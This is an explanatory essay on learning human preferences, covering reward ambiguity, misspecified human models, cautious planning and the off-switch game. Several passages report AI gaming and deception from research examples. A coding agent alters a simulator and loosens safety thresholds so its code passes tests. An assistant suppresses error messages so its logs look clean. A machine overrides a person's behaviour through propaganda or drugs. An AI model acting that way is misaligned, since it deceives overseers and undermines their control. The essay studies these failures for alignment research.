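The things people have kept intact are also evidence of what they want. In Shah and colleagues' main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is whole, although Alice has been moving around the room. For each candidate reward, the robot's algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's present state, and it favors the rewards that make that state most probable. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it, so the algorithm infers that she wants it whole, and the robot walks around it.

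*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a spotless carpet next to a paved path, which suggests people have avoided the carpet on purpose. The first experiments used small grids and gave the robot the dynamics of its environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots that move continuously, and its algorithm reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it.

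The method can detect a preference only if Alice had a chance to violate it. In another room, the vase stood far from any path she would have taken, so the algorithm gave it almost no weight, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way, and it left the vase alone. On a larger scale, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues, who give this example, think the limitation matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable systems.

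An intact vase can show that Alice cares about it, but it shows little about how much. Suppose Alice has a β of 1 and has had a hundred chances to take a shortcut through the vase. The vase survives with a probability of 51 percent if breaking it is worse by 5, and almost certainly survives if breaking it is worse by 20. The intact vase favors 20 over 5 by only about two to one, and it can't distinguish 20 from 2,000.

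The same observation about the state of the world leads to a way to measure how bad an outcome is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale with two reference points. The upper one is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the machine. The lower one is the value of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world that jumps to a random state at every step. If the machine breaks a vase, the outcome is just below the upper point. An outcome near the lower point means that the machine has undone most of what people have achieved.

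Unlike regret, this scale separates ruin from a missed opportunity. A machine can have a large regret just by delivering fewer parcels than it could. But placing a flood on the scale requires knowing the true reward, which the courier's behavior didn't determine.

### Treating the unknown as dangerous

A machine that can't learn how bad a disaster is might still detect its own uncertainty about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to hand-written rewards. In one example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She tests it on maps without lava and doesn't think to mention lava in the reward. A robot that follows her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it encounters.

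Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. They assume that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behavior on the maps she had in mind. The probability that she writes a reward w̃ when her true reward is w* is proportional to

exp(β · E[true reward earned on the training maps by a robot that follows w̃]).

The training maps contain no lava, so the value of lava in w* does not affect this expression. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about that value as it was at the start.

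The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximizes the average drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. In their experiments, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps contained 5 percent lava. The robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain.

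The robot also mostly avoided lava in a harder version, where it saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a label. It did worse when the engineer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The sorting made it considerably harder for the robot to find a reward on the 50 numbers that matched behavior planned on the sorted squares, and the robot also had to work out how uncertain that reward was.

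Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a reference point. If the analyst gives one action a reward of zero under every candidate reward function, the planner chooses that action unless another is better under all of them. The choice of zero is usually arbitrary, so the analyst in effect decides which option counts as safe. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the robot's typical behavior on the training maps.

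The machine at the dam can use the same rule. If the candidate losses are 200 and 2,000,000, it refuses the new route, which is sensible because the two errors are so unequal. But if the largest loss on its list is 4,000, it accepts. Whoever wrote the list set the worst case, since the courier's behavior doesn't limit how large the loss could be.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the designer's choice explicit. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, and the designer sets L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also lets a mentor take over at random times, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do.

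Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. They also prove that when the agent acts on its own, it is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize. No computer could run this idealized agent exactly. The bound on its lost performance includes terms in L² and L³, so a designer who picks a very large L to be safe may have to wait a very long time for a useful agent.

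### Asking before anything happens

A person can judge a disaster without anyone causing it. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to a person, who chooses which of a few candidate rewards works best on each of several maps. The planner avoids squares whose value differs widely among the rewards that are still possible. In small grid worlds, the method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers. An earlier method that used questions about only one map came close after about 50 answers but never found the reward completely.

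Liampas's machine needed about 40 answers when new kinds of terrain kept appearing. All of them came from a program with access to the true reward, and people would find it harder to compare reward functions. Liampas also warns that if the penalty for uncertainty is too large, the machine may choose a harmful action whose reward is known exactly over a good one whose reward is uncertain.

People can judge behavior more easily than reward functions. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the machine therefore generates scenes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The machine first explores at random to learn how the world works, then searches for four kinds of scene: those on which its reward models disagree, those they rate highest, those they rate lowest, and those least like anything already labeled.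 The highest-rated scenes are especially useful because they show the person what the machine would do if it optimized its current reward, including any errors it would exploit.

In one test, an agent trained in the lower left of a square with a trap in the upper right, and later had to start beside the trap. The method identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which got labels only for positions the agent visited, identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. Simulated users again gave the labels.

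The best level of realism for the scenes depended on the task. The agent in the square had to ask about positions it couldn't have reached with the movements it had learned, but in a car-racing game the most realistic scenes worked best.

A machine can invent only what its model of the world can represent, and random exploration may not reach the worst outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that causing a catastrophe often takes skill. A coding agent that acted at random on an energy grid's software would rarely get a change accepted, and would be even less likely to cause a blackout. Catastrophes are therefore missing from data produced by demonstrators competent enough to avoid them or explorers without the skill to cause them.

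Reddy and colleagues also don't try to learn how bad an unsafe state is. The designer assigns every unsafe state the same reward in advance. An "unsafe" label would keep the machine off the dam, but the machine couldn't use it to decide whether to accept a small risk of a flood.

To learn the size of the loss, the machine could ask hypothetical questions about the gambles that Amin and Singh's experimenter would have to impose for real. If the loss lies somewhere between 200 and 2,000,000, four yes-or-no questions are enough to find it within a factor of two. To decide about the new route, the machine only needs to ask whether the courier would take a one-in-a-thousand risk of a flood to gain 5. But people's answers about very small probabilities are often inconsistent.

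Alternatively, the machine can ask what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and can ask a mentor for the right action in any of them. The agent tries to maximize its chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe, but it never observes how risky its actions were.

Their first theorem shows that if the mentor's choices can follow any pattern, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, situations fall into many small groups, and the right action in one group provides no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and a wrong action adds on average a risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess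 in at least 9,000 of the groups. It completes all the rounds without a catastrophe about once in 77,000 attempts.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows its best guess about the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor when the situation is too different from every one in which the mentor recommended the action it would take. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both fall to zero.

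The rates depend heavily on the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks in 10 percent of a million rounds with one dimension and 72 percent with ten. Halving the extra risk takes 8 times as many rounds with one dimension and about two million times as many with ten.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent must also earn reward in a world where it can't undo some steps. Its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, although the bounds again get much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

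In the 2024 model, the guarantee holds for every pattern of risks that fits the assumptions, so the agent doesn't need to know how risky anything is, but the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. If the machine asks about the route along the foot of the dam, the mentor has to decide whether a flood is a loss of more than 5,000.

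### What people put into words

The best reply is that people can describe outcomes they never demonstrate. The courier has never breached the dam but can say that flooding the town would be unforgivable. People have written in detail about floods, wars and plagues, both real and imagined, and language models have learned much of what they wrote. The dangers in these experiments, such as lava, traps and broken vases, have common names, and a current language model could warn about any of them. A machine that starts with this knowledge already has reason to avoid lava, unlike the robot that considered rewards of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely for it.

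This reply considerably weakens the argument from missing demonstrations, but people can't describe every disaster in advance. Marklund and colleagues observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list. In their example, a coding agent has to reduce the number of outages on an energy grid. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

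They also prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a designer must supply to make a very capable machine safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome times the number of safe outcomes the designer must specify before one is likely to be attainable. For the coding agent, they suggest the first factor might be terabytes and the second millions or billions.

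However, the basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is false, which is why language is useful. Someone who says blackouts are bad has ruled out an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to categories of outcomes, and argue that the amount of information needed would still be prohibitive. But their argument assumes that a whole category is no easier to attain than a single outcome in it. That seems wrong for a category as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt", since some version of it is nearly always attainable.

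The coding agent's plan is also a new route to a harm that people have often described, and so are many undescribed disasters. Refrigerators contained chlorofluorocarbons for more than forty years before chemists explained, in 1974, how these gases could destroy the ozone layer. People already considered skin cancer bad, but they didn't know the chemistry by which these gases could lead to more of it. A machine that can predict consequences well and identify which ones people dread could recognize such a disaster before anyone had described it.

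Language helps less with new kinds of outcome, about which people have said nothing or have said conflicting things. Dragan's example of making people falsely believe they are happy is a mild case of this, because a language model's judgment of it depended on the form of the answer.

Words are also vague about size. "Catastrophic" can describe a loss of 200 or 2,000,000. Some statements are misleading if a machine takes them literally. People say a human life is beyond price, but a machine that acted on this could never drive a van, since every trip has some chance of killing someone.

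Government agencies publish figures for the value of preventing a death, based largely on the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. These figures are informative because people knowingly take the risks, so their choices set an upper limit as well as a lower one on how much they value avoiding death. There is no comparable figure for human extinction, because nobody has taken a job that pays extra in return for a slightly higher chance of it.

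Labeling an outcome catastrophic is enough for most decisions, because a machine can then refuse any substantial risk of it. How bad the outcome is matters when the risk is tiny and the gain is large. Suppose a machine could save ten million lives with a new treatment, at a one-in-a-million risk of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. Two people who both consider extinction a catastrophe could disagree about whether to take that risk. One who counts only the eight billion people alive today would expect to lose 8,000 lives and should accept, while one who also counts future generations, and thinks extinction would prevent more than ten trillion lives, should refuse.

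## Whether ambiguity and a wrong human model are one problem

A courier who drives onto the dam may have misread a sign or may not mind a flood. Inferring a reward from behavior requires separating what a person wants from how they pursue it. The earlier sections treated ambiguity and misspecification as separate difficulties. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong treat the reward and the human model as two unknowns in one inference, which raises the question of whether the two difficulties are one.

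### A planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to *decompose* it into the planner and reward that produced it. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

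Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: for any reward, choose the planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. It also has a statistical form. The probability of seeing π if the reward is R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

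where the sum runs over all planners. This probability has no value until someone says how likely each planner is.

Amin and Singh distinguished a harmless ambiguity from one that goes away once the observer has seen the person in enough environments. Mindermann and Armstrong write that their ambiguity, unlike these, "is practically relevant" and that watching the person in more environments does not remove it. They are right about their own ambiguity, but they overstate the contrast. Nobody can watch people in every environment, so in practice some of Amin and Singh's second kind of ambiguity remains too.

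They use a bound by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how much is at stake. Whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because if R is a candidate, so is −R. Under the courier's original reward, always taking the shortcut is worth 12, always taking the main road 8, and staying parked 0. With the signs reversed, these policies are worth −12, −8 and 0. A machine that always takes the main road has a regret of 4 under the original reward and 8 under the reversed one. For every policy the two regrets add up to 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more, which is half the largest possible regret.

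The bound applies to a machine that can't rule out any reward. One reviewer, in the reviews published by NIPS (2018), found little new in this part of the paper and advised giving more weight to the results on simplicity.

### Five accounts of one habit

Theorems that assume nothing often lose their force once a learner prefers simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that simplicity doesn't help here.

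Suppose the procrastinating courier never plans the next day's route. In the *intended* account, which people who know the courier would give, planning is worth 3 but seems worth −3 in the evening because the courier halves the value of later rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three *degenerate* accounts that fit any policy, and a fourth alternative by reversing the signs in the intended account.

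| Account | What the courier wants | How the courier chooses | What a machine with this reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Planning is better by 3 | Counts later rewards at half | Plans |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Never plans, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for each usual action, 0 for any other | Takes the best immediate reward | Doesn't plan |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each usual action, 0 for any other | Takes the worst immediate reward | Plans |
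| Sign-flipped | Planning is worse by 3 | As in the intended account, but aims for the lowest total | Doesn't plan |

All five predict the same behavior. Advice based on the anti-greedy reward is right about planning only by accident, because it is to do the opposite of everything the courier does, including stopping at red lights.

### How much simplicity can decide

Mindermann and Armstrong measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A program for the simplest pair that fits the courier's policy can be extended to compute that policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, those lines define a planner that always returns this policy and a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more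 complex than the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, adding two negations to a program for the intended pair produces the sign-flipped one.

These results are proved only for programming languages that can express such steps briefly. In a contrived language, the intended pair could be the single symbol 0, while every other pair needed a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

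But a slightly more complex pair can still be much less probable. A simplicity prior usually halves the probability for each additional bit of program, so if the extra lines take 20 bits, a degenerate pair could be a million times less probable than the simplest pair. A NIPS reviewer made a related criticism of the submitted draft, which showed only that the degenerate pairs belong to a group of simple pairs whose size grows exponentially with a constant that might be large. The theorems therefore don't show that a learner will choose a degenerate pair, because that depends on whether the intended pair is even longer.

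The sign-flipped pair is less dangerous than it looks if it is even slightly longer than the intended one. Suppose the two negations take 5 bits, which makes the flipped pair 32 times less probable. A machine that averages the two rewards by probability gets (32R − R)/33, or about 0.94R, which ranks all policies the same way R does. But the intended pair might not be the shorter one, because a list of penalties and a planner that seeks them out might take fewer symbols.

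Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong also count a program's running time. This doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself, or the other two pairs if the planner can read the reward's program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

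### Whether the intended account is the simplest

The remaining step is the conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong give three arguments for it.

One argument is that an intended pair contains precise facts about a person's biases. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an intended pair would have to specify by how much. Another argument is that whether a choice counts as a mistake depends on who is judging. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The last argument is that people have studied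 human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to preferences.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments rely on the wrong comparison. Human behavior is extremely complex, so the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. In that case, the shortest program for a degenerate pair would contain the intended pair, because it would need that pair to compute the policy. A search that began with the simplest programs would therefore find the intended pair first.

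Kokotajlo added that, by the same argument, physicists could not use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, since a "law" that lists everything that ever happens also fits the evidence. He suspected that simplicity is insufficient for inferring preferences, but thought Mindermann and Armstrong had not shown it.

Armstrong answered that the intended pair contains information about bias that the degenerate pairs lack. From the intended pair, one can calculate how far the courier falls short of the best choice in every situation. The degenerate pairs give only trivial answers. The courier never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy accounts, and always makes the worst possible choice under the anti-greedy account. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. If one file unpacks into the policy and another into the policy plus a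 long table of biases, the second must be longer, unless the table can be derived simply from the policy. He granted that a simple derivation might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion. If the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended pair, the table of biases adds almost no length. He is right about the logic, and Armstrong conceded that this step has much less formal support than the others. The disagreement is therefore about how brains produce behavior, and it can't be settled by a theorem about programs.

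In the same exchange, Rohin Shah gave a reason to side with Armstrong. A program that predicts behavior doesn't have to contain a planner or a reward. If N decompositions are about as simple as the intended one, the chance that the intended one is the simplest is about 1 in N, unless simplicity is connected to correctness. Physics may have such a connection, because the world may run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions. Shah said he would be astonished if people's behavior were driven by trying to maximize a reward in their heads.

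This is a better argument for the conjecture than the long history of failed attempts. But if Shah is right, there may be no single true reward to find. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post that builds on the theorem, accepts something like this. According to the post, we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, whereas in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" we attribute beliefs and aims to something in order to predict it.

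### Two ways to go wrong with the same data

In Mindermann and Armstrong's framework, misspecifying the human model seems to be a bad way of resolving an ambiguity. The noisy courier from earlier plans on about 27 percent of evenings. If the courier multiplies later rewards by k and the time that planning saves is worth x, the record determines only that kx = 6. The courier may have no bias and value the saved time at 6, or halve later rewards and value it at 12. Every pair of k and x with that product fits the record equally well, so an observer who assumes no bias has chosen one pair without evidence. Christiano's argument about goals and errors has the same structure.

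Many pairs of planner and reward generally fit a person's behavior, and a behavior model keeps only the pairs with a particular planner. Ambiguity in the earlier sense means that several rewards remain, while misspecification means that the model has excluded the true pair.

This view has a practical advantage, because widening the model turns an undetected error into a known uncertainty. An observer who assumes no bias is sure that planning is worth −3 and has no reason to ask the courier about it. One who thinks k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 calculates that planning is worth between −3 and 3, so asking could change the decision. The observer still needs a model of the courier to interpret the answer, since the courier would say yes at noon and no in the evening. And an observer who allows every possible planner learns nothing, because any reward then fits.

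A wide model can also make a machine more dangerous if the machine can override people's behavior, for instance through propaganda or drugs, a case Mindermann and Armstrong consider in another appendix. Suppose a machine could make the courier insist on staying parked forever. It assigns a 98 percent probability to this only damaging the courier's judgment, and a 2 percent probability to the new behavior expressing what the courier really wants. If granting that wish would be worth 1,000, the expected value of doing so is 20, more than the 12 that the courier gets from deliveries. A machine that maximizes expected reward would therefore override the courier because of a planner it considers very unlikely.

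### Learning biases from data

A possible compromise is to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards in seven squares. Some demonstrators planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. Each of these six kinds also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators. A neural network that can represent many ways of planning stood in for the unknown planner.

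Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one grid to the next, but not the sign-flipped account, which treats a perfect planner as someone who has the reversed reward and pursues its worst outcome in every grid. They therefore added one of two assumptions. In one version, the learner knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations and could infer the planner from those. In the other, it knew no rewards but assumed that demonstrators were close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adapt.

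They measured how much of the best possible reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly with the reward it had learned. The averages over all twelve demonstrators were as follows:

| Treatment of the planner | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
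| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Mindermann and Armstrong's problem in practice. This version predicted behavior best but earned almost nothing, so choosing the method with the most accurate predictions would have meant choosing the worst reward. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 percent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the next best method, and it led for the other eleven demonstrators too. The planner and the reward together captured a good deal about the demonstrators, but the reward was useless without the planner it had been learned with.

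Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learned planners than the averages suggest, because the network plans only approximately. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm earned 98 percent, while the learned planners earned between 86 and 89 percent. The researchers concluded that planning approximately lost much more than learning biases gained. But the exact algorithm did well only when its assumption about the demonstrator was roughly right. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it earned less than 9 percent, while both learned planners earned about 91 percent.

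The experiment supports the idea that misspecification is a case of resolving ambiguity badly. With the same demonstrations and a wider choice of planners, the learner found better rewards on average. But it needed information that the demonstrations didn't contain, either the rewards for some tasks or the assumption that people are nearly rational. A bias that stays the same in 8,000 similar grids is also easier to learn than the biases of a person who may be careful with money but careless about time.

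### A correct model that leaves a harmful ambiguity

Reward ambiguity can remain even with the right model of the human. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a clean log may mean that the assistant hid a failure.

Developers usually learn rewards from such judgments as if the person saw everything. This is misspecification, and it trains the assistant to produce logs that look good. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the person observes, and this training produces a suboptimal policy, the assistant does at least one of two things. It makes the person overrate its work more than they would have overrated the best policy's, or it gives up real value to keep the person from underrating it. A doctoral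 student does the second when they spend a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

They then suppose that developers know exactly what the person believes after seeing each log. For example, when a log reports a successful installation, the person might think it 90 percent likely that error messages were on and 10 percent likely that they were off. If a success is worth a with messages on and b with messages off, developers can learn only the weighted average, 0.9a + 0.1b, from the person's judgments of that log. The true values might be 6 and 1, which average 5.5. But values of 1 and 46 also average 5.5, and if installations usually succeed, a machine with those values will turn the messages off every time. More judgments of the same logs won't distinguish the two rewards, and neither will a better understanding of the person, since the developers'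 model of the person is already right.

This resembles successor redistribution, with the person's beliefs in place of the dynamics. Redistribution did no harm as long as the odds stayed the same, because the courier couldn't choose between a delivery and the ditch after entering the mud. Here, the machine chooses whether messages are on, so the ambiguity does harm even in the setting where the machine learned the reward. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the person's judgments can't rule out adding a constant to the values of whole episodes, or changing those values in any way that averages zero under each of the person's beliefs and that some reward function could produce.

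Lang and colleagues tested the correct belief model in four simulated cases. The usual method found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. Ambiguity explains the one failure, but it was also present in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck. So correcting the model helped a great deal, but it worked reliably only where the judgments were enough to determine what the person wanted.

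Another of their theorems shows that if the correct model leaves no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values. How small depends on how clearly the person's beliefs separate the possible outcomes.

For example, suppose a second kind of log leaves the person 80 percent confident that messages were on. The two averages, 5.5 and 5, then determine that a is 6 and b is 1. But if developers wrongly assume 85 percent for the second log, they calculate that b is −3.5. Now suppose the second log instead leaves the person only 10 percent confident. If developers assume 15 percent, they are again wrong by five percentage points, but they calculate that b is 0.7, which is close to the true value. The error in b is fifteen times as large when the two logs lead to similar beliefs. A slightly wrong model therefore causes the largest errors where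 the data barely distinguish one reward from another, as in Skalse and Abate's results on small errors in the dynamics.

Nobody could list a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore model beliefs about a limited number of features. Their main example is a simulated robot hand that evaluators praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can credit the praise to grasping instead of to what the hand did. The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible sequence of events are weighted sums of the features that evaluators believe they see in the observations. If no observation makes an evaluator believe that the hand is merely in front of the ball, the feedback may not determine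 how bad that is.

Lang and Forré also show that developers can safely use a wide model in place of the true one if it *covers* the true model and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain the features that people use, but they haven't tested this. Even a model that fits perfectly can be useless. One with "goodness" as its only feature could represent both people's values and their feedback, but developers would already have to know what people value to specify how much goodness each outcome contains.

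Ambiguity and misspecification are one problem in that both come from inferring two unknowns, the reward and the human model, from the behavior they jointly produce. But they need different remedies. When the model is right but several rewards fit, the remedy is an observation that distinguishes them, such as a log entry showing whether error messages were on. When the model is wrong, better observations may reveal the conflict, but correcting the model takes information about which of a person's choices are mistakes.

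### Where normative assumptions could come from

Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of information *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that no amount of observed behavior could establish. They don't think the theorem makes the problem hopeless, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

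Shah and colleagues' additions are simple examples, one stating that people are nearly rational and the other what they want in certain tasks. It is hard to say how many such statements a machine needs. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong estimated that two bits of information would exclude the degenerate pairs. But pairs almost as bad would then fit, and excluding those would take more information, until someone had in effect written out the intended pair by hand.

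Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

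In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong describes a more hopeful possibility. People would label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias. The labels would give a machine a rough idea of what a preference is, and it could then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, these texts are only more behavior to explain, and a machine could explain people's writing about their own mistakes as the rational pursuit of some other goal.

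Armstrong also argues that this could fail if preferences and biases are so entangled that a few labels don't separate them. He argues, for example, that anchoring formally resembles a taste more than it resembles other biases, such as hindsight bias. A machine might then sort the labeled cases correctly and make large mistakes everywhere else. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly defined.

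In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often discount the future more in their actions than in their stated wishes, so a difference between the two may reveal a bias. The procrastinating courier, for example, might approve of a machine that planned the route each evening. Martin expected this comparison to reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but not to zero. Someone still has to assume that the courier's approval is a better guide than the courier's habits, and habits may be the better guide for a person who says the right things to impress others.

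Some critics doubt the problem is as serious as Mindermann and Armstrong suggest. One NIPS reviewer noted that their paper makes strong claims about people without any data from them, and that existing methods perform well enough even though they don't recover the true reward. The second point is fair for tasks like driving, where treating people as nearly rational is a reasonable normative assumption and engineers can see whether the result is good. It is less reassuring where the engineers share the bias of the people being modeled or can't judge the result.

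Language models have made part of Armstrong's hopeful scenario real. They learn from a large amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticize each other's choices, and a current model can easily recognize that a courier who keeps putting off planning probably wishes they didn't. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models get normative assumptions from the writing. When nearly everyone agrees that something is a mistake, a machine can use that judgment to choose between rewards that fit the same behavior. But the writing also includes disagreements, like the one about Slovic and Tversky's gambles, and whoever decides which judgment the machine should follow in those cases also decides part of what it will assume people want.

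## Whether a machine can act safely while the reward stays ambiguous

Some ambiguity will probably remain however much a machine reads and observes, and the machine will have to act anyway. To make this safe, Russell proposes a machine that pursues human preferences but starts out uncertain about them. His main example, in Scientific American, is the off switch. The machine benefits from having one because it expects a person to press it only to prevent something people don't want. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell adds that such a machine will ask questions, request permission and defer.

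### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Both players gain if the machine learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to ask, even if nobody programs either as a goal.

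In the paper's example, the person makes two office supplies and the machine then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine can make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the machine follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they are worth 1, but the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the machine's is worth 4.1 more. An observer who assumes that people act as if no machine were watching therefore has the wrong model of this person.

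The paper also proves that once the person has left and the machine can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximize the average of the possible rewards, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would let a person stop it. Suppose a machine manages the courier's business and plans to sell the old van. The sale is worth 10 to the courier if the van is just a tool, and −20 if the courier is attached to it. The machine can sell the van at once, announce the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the courier can allow the sale or switch the machine off.

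If the machine assigns a 20 percent probability to the courier being attached to the van, selling it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the courier will stop any bad sale. The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

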